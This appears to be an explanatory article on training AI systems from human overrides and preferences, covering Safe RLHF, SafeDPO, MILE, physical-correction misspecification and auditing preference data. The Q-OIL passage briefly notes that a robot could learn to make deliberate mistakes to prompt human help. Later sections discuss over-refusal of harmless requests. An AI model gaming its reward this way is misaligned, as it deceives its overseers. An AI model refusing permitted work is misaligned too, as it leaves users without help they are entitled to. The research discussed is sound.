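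Dai and colleagues trained a small model, Alpaca-7B, for three rounds. On their test prompts, the share of answers that people labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human judges also rated the final model 364 Elo points higher for helpfulness, which corresponds to winning about 89% of comparisons with the original.

The separation accounts for only part of the improvement, because in later rounds the researchers also added new prompts they had written to provoke harmful answers. A fairer test used only the answers from the first round. In that test, ordinary RLHF trained on annotators' single overall preferences made the model more helpful, but improved harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. The researchers also tried subtracting the cost from the reward at seven fixed weights from 0.01 to 100, and none did as well as the adjustable multiplier. GPT-4 judged these comparisons.

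Separate questions also produced more consistent labels. Annotators agreed on 69.00% of helpfulness judgments and 66.53% of safety judgments, compared with 61.65% when they gave one overall preference. They still disagreed on about a third of the pairs. The labels also took a lot of work to produce. The annotation company tested about 200 candidates and kept 70, who needed two written guides because some found the distinction between helpful and harmless artificial. The researchers then checked at least 10% of every batch.

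### Later versions of the safety limit

Safe RLHF limits only the average cost. Nine answers with a cost of −5 and one with a cost of 15 meet a limit of −3, although the tenth could be very dangerous. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors with stricter limits. HC-RLHF (2025) adds a statistical guarantee that holds with high confidence, and RAD (2026) constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and balances reward against cost while it writes, so a developer could tighten the limit without retraining.

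Other successors are designed to make training less demanding. Safe RLHF trains a reward model, a cost model and the language model. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (2025) criticises the memory and computation this requires, and proposes a method that trains two models. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty, so there is no multiplier to adjust. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) keeps the original multiplier and applies almost the same update to models that handle images as well as text.

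SafeDPO, which *BSO* (2026) describes, uses a yes-or-no safety label for each answer instead of the separate cost model. Where people preferred an unsafe answer to a safe one, it swaps the two, so that the safe answer is marked as preferred. It then trains on the pairs directly. If a reviewer labelled the insecure line in the login page example unsafe and the alternative safe, SafeDPO would train the assistant to prefer the alternative, however often programmers accepted the insecure line. But a yes-or-no label doesn't distinguish a minor weakness from a catastrophic one.

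These methods use safety labels differently, but they all need people or a trained classifier to supply them. A hospital or car company could have reviewers label only the overridden cases, which would be cheaper than labelling everything but would miss dangerous actions that nobody overrode.

### Inferring why someone stepped in

If nobody recorded the reason for an override, a developer has to infer it from the override and its circumstances. Distributional preference learning can show that a dataset probably mixes several standards, but it does not assign a motive to each entry.

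Korkmaz and Bıyık model the decision to intervene. Their example is a robot moving quickly towards a jar at the edge of a kitchen counter. The person predicts what the robot will do and compares it with what they would do themselves. The probability that they intervene is

Φ(*Q*ₕ − *Q*ᵣ − *c*)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, *Q*ₕ is the value of the human's action, *Q*ᵣ is the average value of the actions they expect from the robot, and *c* is the effort of intervening. If *Q*ₕ is 5, *Q*ᵣ is 3 and *c* is 1, the probability is Φ(1), or 84%. If the jar is plastic, the robot can do less damage. Raising *Q*ᵣ to 4.5 cuts the probability to 31%.

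The robot has no access to these values. The training method, MILE, assumes that the probability of a person choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's value, so the difference in value between two actions equals the difference in their log probabilities. This lets MILE train two neural networks together, one for the robot's policy and one for what the person expects the robot to do.

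A real robot arm trained this way could put an octagonal block through a tight hole 80% of the time after four rounds of three attempts each. Methods that imitate the human, including HG-DAgger and Sirius, made little progress with the same amount of supervision. In a study with 10 people, the model predicted interventions better than an ordinary neural network.

However, MILE predicts when people intervene without identifying why. Danger, a mismatch with the person's preferences, and slowness can all lower *Q*ᵣ, and the model has no separate term for each. It also doesn't measure effort, because the researchers set *c* by hand, at values from 3 to 150 depending on the task.

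A model may also attribute an intervention to the wrong moment. *Q-OIL* recorded about 200,000 steps of supervised robot work and found that, relative to the best available action, the robot's next action was nearly as good just before an intervention as at other times. The difference was that progress had stalled or reversed in the preceding steps. Korkmaz and Bıyık acknowledge that their model uses only the current state. But a model based on progress cannot separate the motives either, since a person may step in during a stall because the robot is stuck or because they are tired of waiting.

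*Learning from Human Corrections through Temporal Preferences* (2026) builds preference pairs from the robot's behaviour before and after an intervention. These pairs provide more comparisons from each correction, but the earlier behaviour could rank low either because it was dangerous or because it was merely slow.

### Recognising a correction the robot cannot explain

Sometimes a robot should not learn from a correction, because the person cares about something the robot cannot represent. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the way a person pushes a robot arm to estimate how likely this is.

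Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup and tracks only the cup's height above the table. A person twists the wrist to hold the cup upright, and the cup also drops a little. If the robot treats every push as a correction to height, it will learn to carry cups lower. But a light downward push would have been an easier way to lower the cup, so the person was probably correcting something else.

The robot calculates the easiest push that would have had the same effect on the features it knows. Its confidence that it understands the correction is

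*k*/(2*w*(*e* − *e*\*))

where *k* is the number of joints the person can push, *w* is the weight the person puts on their own effort, *e* is the squared force of the actual push, and *e*\* is the squared force of the easiest one. With *k* = 7 and *w* = 0.5, a push of 12 when 10 would have been enough gives a confidence of 3.5. A push of 12 when 2 would have been enough gives 0.7. The robot converts this into a probability that the correction concerns a feature it knows, using trials in which the researchers had told people what to correct. If the probability is 20%, it learns only a fifth as much from the correction.

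Twelve people tested the method on four household tasks. When they corrected something the robot could represent, it learned about as well as a robot that treated every correction as reliable. When they corrected something it could not represent, its behaviour ended up closer to what they wanted, and they noticed fewer unwanted changes.

The method can still assign high confidence to a wrong explanation if two features tend to change together. In another test, Bobu and colleagues asked people to show the robot how to keep a cup away from their bodies. Some of the movements also kept the cup away from a laptop. The robot's model included the laptop but not people's bodies, so it inferred that those people were protecting the laptop.

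### What has to vary

These failures all occur because, in the model of the decision to override, an override rate determines only (*h* + *t* + *d* − *c*)/*s*, which combines expected harm, mismatch with taste, delay and effort. To isolate one motive, a developer must observe something that changes it without changing the others.

The two jars could provide such a test for harm. If a robot moves the same way towards a glass jar and a plastic one, and people stop it more often when the jar is glass, the difference probably comes from the harm they expect.

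Varying the waiting time could show how many overrides come from impatience. Suppose a coding agent takes 4 seconds over each step and users interrupt 27% of steps. The developer adds 2 seconds to randomly chosen steps, and users interrupt 50% of those. The log-odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), rise from −1 to 0, so the extra 2 seconds add 1 to *d*/*s*. If every second has the same effect, the usual 4 seconds contribute 2. Without any wait, the log-odds would be −3 and the interruption rate would be about 5%. By this estimate, 22 of the original 27 percentage points, or about four in five interruptions, are convenience overrides.

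The estimate applies to the whole group and does not identify which interruptions were due to impatience. It also extends a straight line to a waiting time that nobody tested. The steps must be chosen at random, because naturally slow steps may be harder and contain more errors.

| Motive | What a developer could vary | What could spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | Whether the user can undo the action | Undoing also makes harmless mistakes cheaper |
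| Taste | The style of outputs that reviewers have judged safe and correct | Users may take an unfamiliar style as a sign of error |
| Delay | The waiting time | Waiting can be dangerous, for example in traffic |

The timing of an intervention also carries some information. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, trained a model to predict when people correct a robot arm from seven features of its motion, such as its progress and how direct its path is. Timing helped the researchers identify the motions that prompt corrections and improved early guesses about where the person wanted the arm to go, but it helped little in learning the task's exact requirements. The same team had earlier found that people intervene sooner, and sometimes unnecessarily, when a robot seems more competent, so a quick intervention is not a reliable sign of danger.

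### Finding the reasons in existing data

A company that already has thousands of preference pairs can look for patterns in what people chose. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, do this without deciding in advance what to look for:

1. They convert both responses in a pair into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, and subtract one from the other.
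2. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each difference using a few features from a small set. Theirs has 32 features, of which about four apply to a typical pair.
3. A language model reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes it in words, such as "refuses user's request". Another model applies the description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep it only if the results match the feature.
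4. A regression estimates how much each feature changes a response's chance of winning, after allowing for length.

The features capture part of what people care about. They scored 0.672 on average at predicting people's choices, where guessing scores 0.5 and a black-box reward model scored 0.766. In one dataset, annotators had also explained their choices. A language model judged that 60.4% of these explanations matched at least one of the four features active in the pair, compared with 33.3% for four randomly chosen inactive features.

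In data from LMArena, a site where users compare chatbots, refusing had the largest effect, lowering a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. The researchers examined the pairs in which this feature was strongest and found correct refusals of toxic requests, which often lost to unsafe answers. But in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, going along with violent or illegal requests lowered the chance of winning by 14 points. A developer who mixed the two datasets would be training on conflicting standards.

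Movva and colleagues then swapped the winner and loser in up to 1,000 LMArena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. They trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, where guessing gets 25% of the safety questions right. The original model got 8.9% right, and the model trained with 1,000 swaps got 46.2%. Its accuracy in other areas, such as mathematics and following instructions, did not change significantly.

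This is a large gain for little effort, but the repaired model still chose wrongly on more than half of the safety questions, and the test did not cover chatbots trained with it. Swapping pairs by feature strength could also reverse some fair complaints about needless refusals, and this risk probably grows as a developer swaps pairs where the feature is weaker.

*SAFER* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to the internal activity of a reward model. It identifies 32 safety-related features and uses them to score preference pairs, so a developer can choose which pairs to alter.

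Auditing works less well for factual errors. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and coding, partly because embeddings are unlikely to capture correctness. In the earlier patient leaflet example, an audit would probably detect the friendlier tone but miss the corrected dose. Rare dangers are also hard to detect, because a set of only 32 features is unlikely to include one for a hazard that appears in one pair in a thousand. Refusals were much more common, at 16% of the LMArena data.

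### Sending each type to a different place

If a developer knows the reasons, even roughly, they can use each type of override for a different purpose.

| Type | Where it goes | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety override | A limit that applies to all users | The limit on cost in Safe RLHF |
| Fault correction | Training examples | Imitation of human takeovers |
| Preference override | A setting for that user | Personal formatting choices in Movva and colleagues |
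| Convenience override | Changes to speed or the interface | GitHub's decision to stop repeating ignored suggestions |

This routing would change what the car learns in the earlier junction example, where training with a pooled penalty led it to pull out every time, causing four near collisions per 100 arrivals. If the developer instead allowed at most one near collision per 200 arrivals, the car could pull out in at most 12.5% of cases. Impatient takeovers would rise from five to about nine per 100 arrivals, and engineers would have to reduce them by helping the car recognise long gaps. The limit is an average, so it would still permit some near collisions.

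Fault corrections also need care. The human's action is often no better than the robot's, so *Q-OIL* uses corrections as hints about what to try. It adds a bonus to the estimated value of the human's actions, but keeps that bonus out of the estimates for earlier steps. If the bonus reached those estimates, the robot would learn to make mistakes that prompt a person to help. The bonus matters less as interventions become rarer. *Q-OIL* raised success rates by 10% to 50% over competing methods.

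For preferences, Movva and colleagues start with an estimate for all users and adjust it for each person. They tested this on the most divisive feature in one dataset, whether a response used paragraphs or bulleted lists. Using up to 16 of a person's conversations, the adjustment improved predictions of that person's choices by at most 1.1%. The gain is small, but the developer can choose to personalise low-risk tastes such as formatting without also learning each user's political preferences, which could trap people in echo chambers.

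### Four hard cases

A single override can belong to more than one type. The edited leaflet corrects a dose, which a reviewer could treat as a safety matter, and makes two sentences friendlier, which the reviewer could treat as a personal preference. But the change of tone also affects safety, because the editor replaced "must not discontinue treatment" with "please check with your doctor", which some patients may read as optional. The corrected dose can't be used directly as a general limit, because the right dose depends on the drug. Someone has to work out the general rule, such as that the dose must match the prescription.

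A takeover is even harder to divide. When a driver cancels a pointless lane change in front of a fast motorcycle, the same movement of the wheel corrects the fault and prevents the danger. The developer can use it both as a training example and as evidence for a limit, as long as the limit takes priority when they conflict.

A taste that most users share should usually become the default, so that new users don't each have to make the same correction. Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs to lists, which suggests using lists by default and letting people switch. But LMArena users also tend to dislike refusals, including correct ones, so popularity is a reasonable way to choose defaults only within safety limits that are set on other grounds.

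Routing also gives people a reason to exaggerate. If a safety override changes the system for everyone and a preference override changes it only for one user, a driver who wants a different route may call it a safety problem. Reviewers could check such claims by adjudication or replay before turning them into shared limits. During the review, the developer could apply a claim to the person who made it, but only if it makes the system more cautious. A doctor who overrides a drug alert may be right that the patient would be in danger without the drug, but accepting that claim without review could silence a useful warning. Extra caution also has drawbacks, since an agent that refuses too many harmless commands is of little use.

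Mislabelling a rare event may do more damage with routing than with pooling. If a shaken driver marks an emergency as a preference, a pooled system still gives it the same small weight as any other takeover. A routed system turns it into a personal setting and learns nothing about the danger. The developer can reduce this risk by checking the recording as well as the label. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 takeovers marked as preferences is really an emergency, and that drivers brake hard in 80% of emergencies but only 2% of the other takeovers. About 21 in every 1,000 would involve hard braking. Reviewing all the hard-braking recordings would catch 80% of the mislabelled emergencies on average, although only about 4% of the reviewed recordings would show one.
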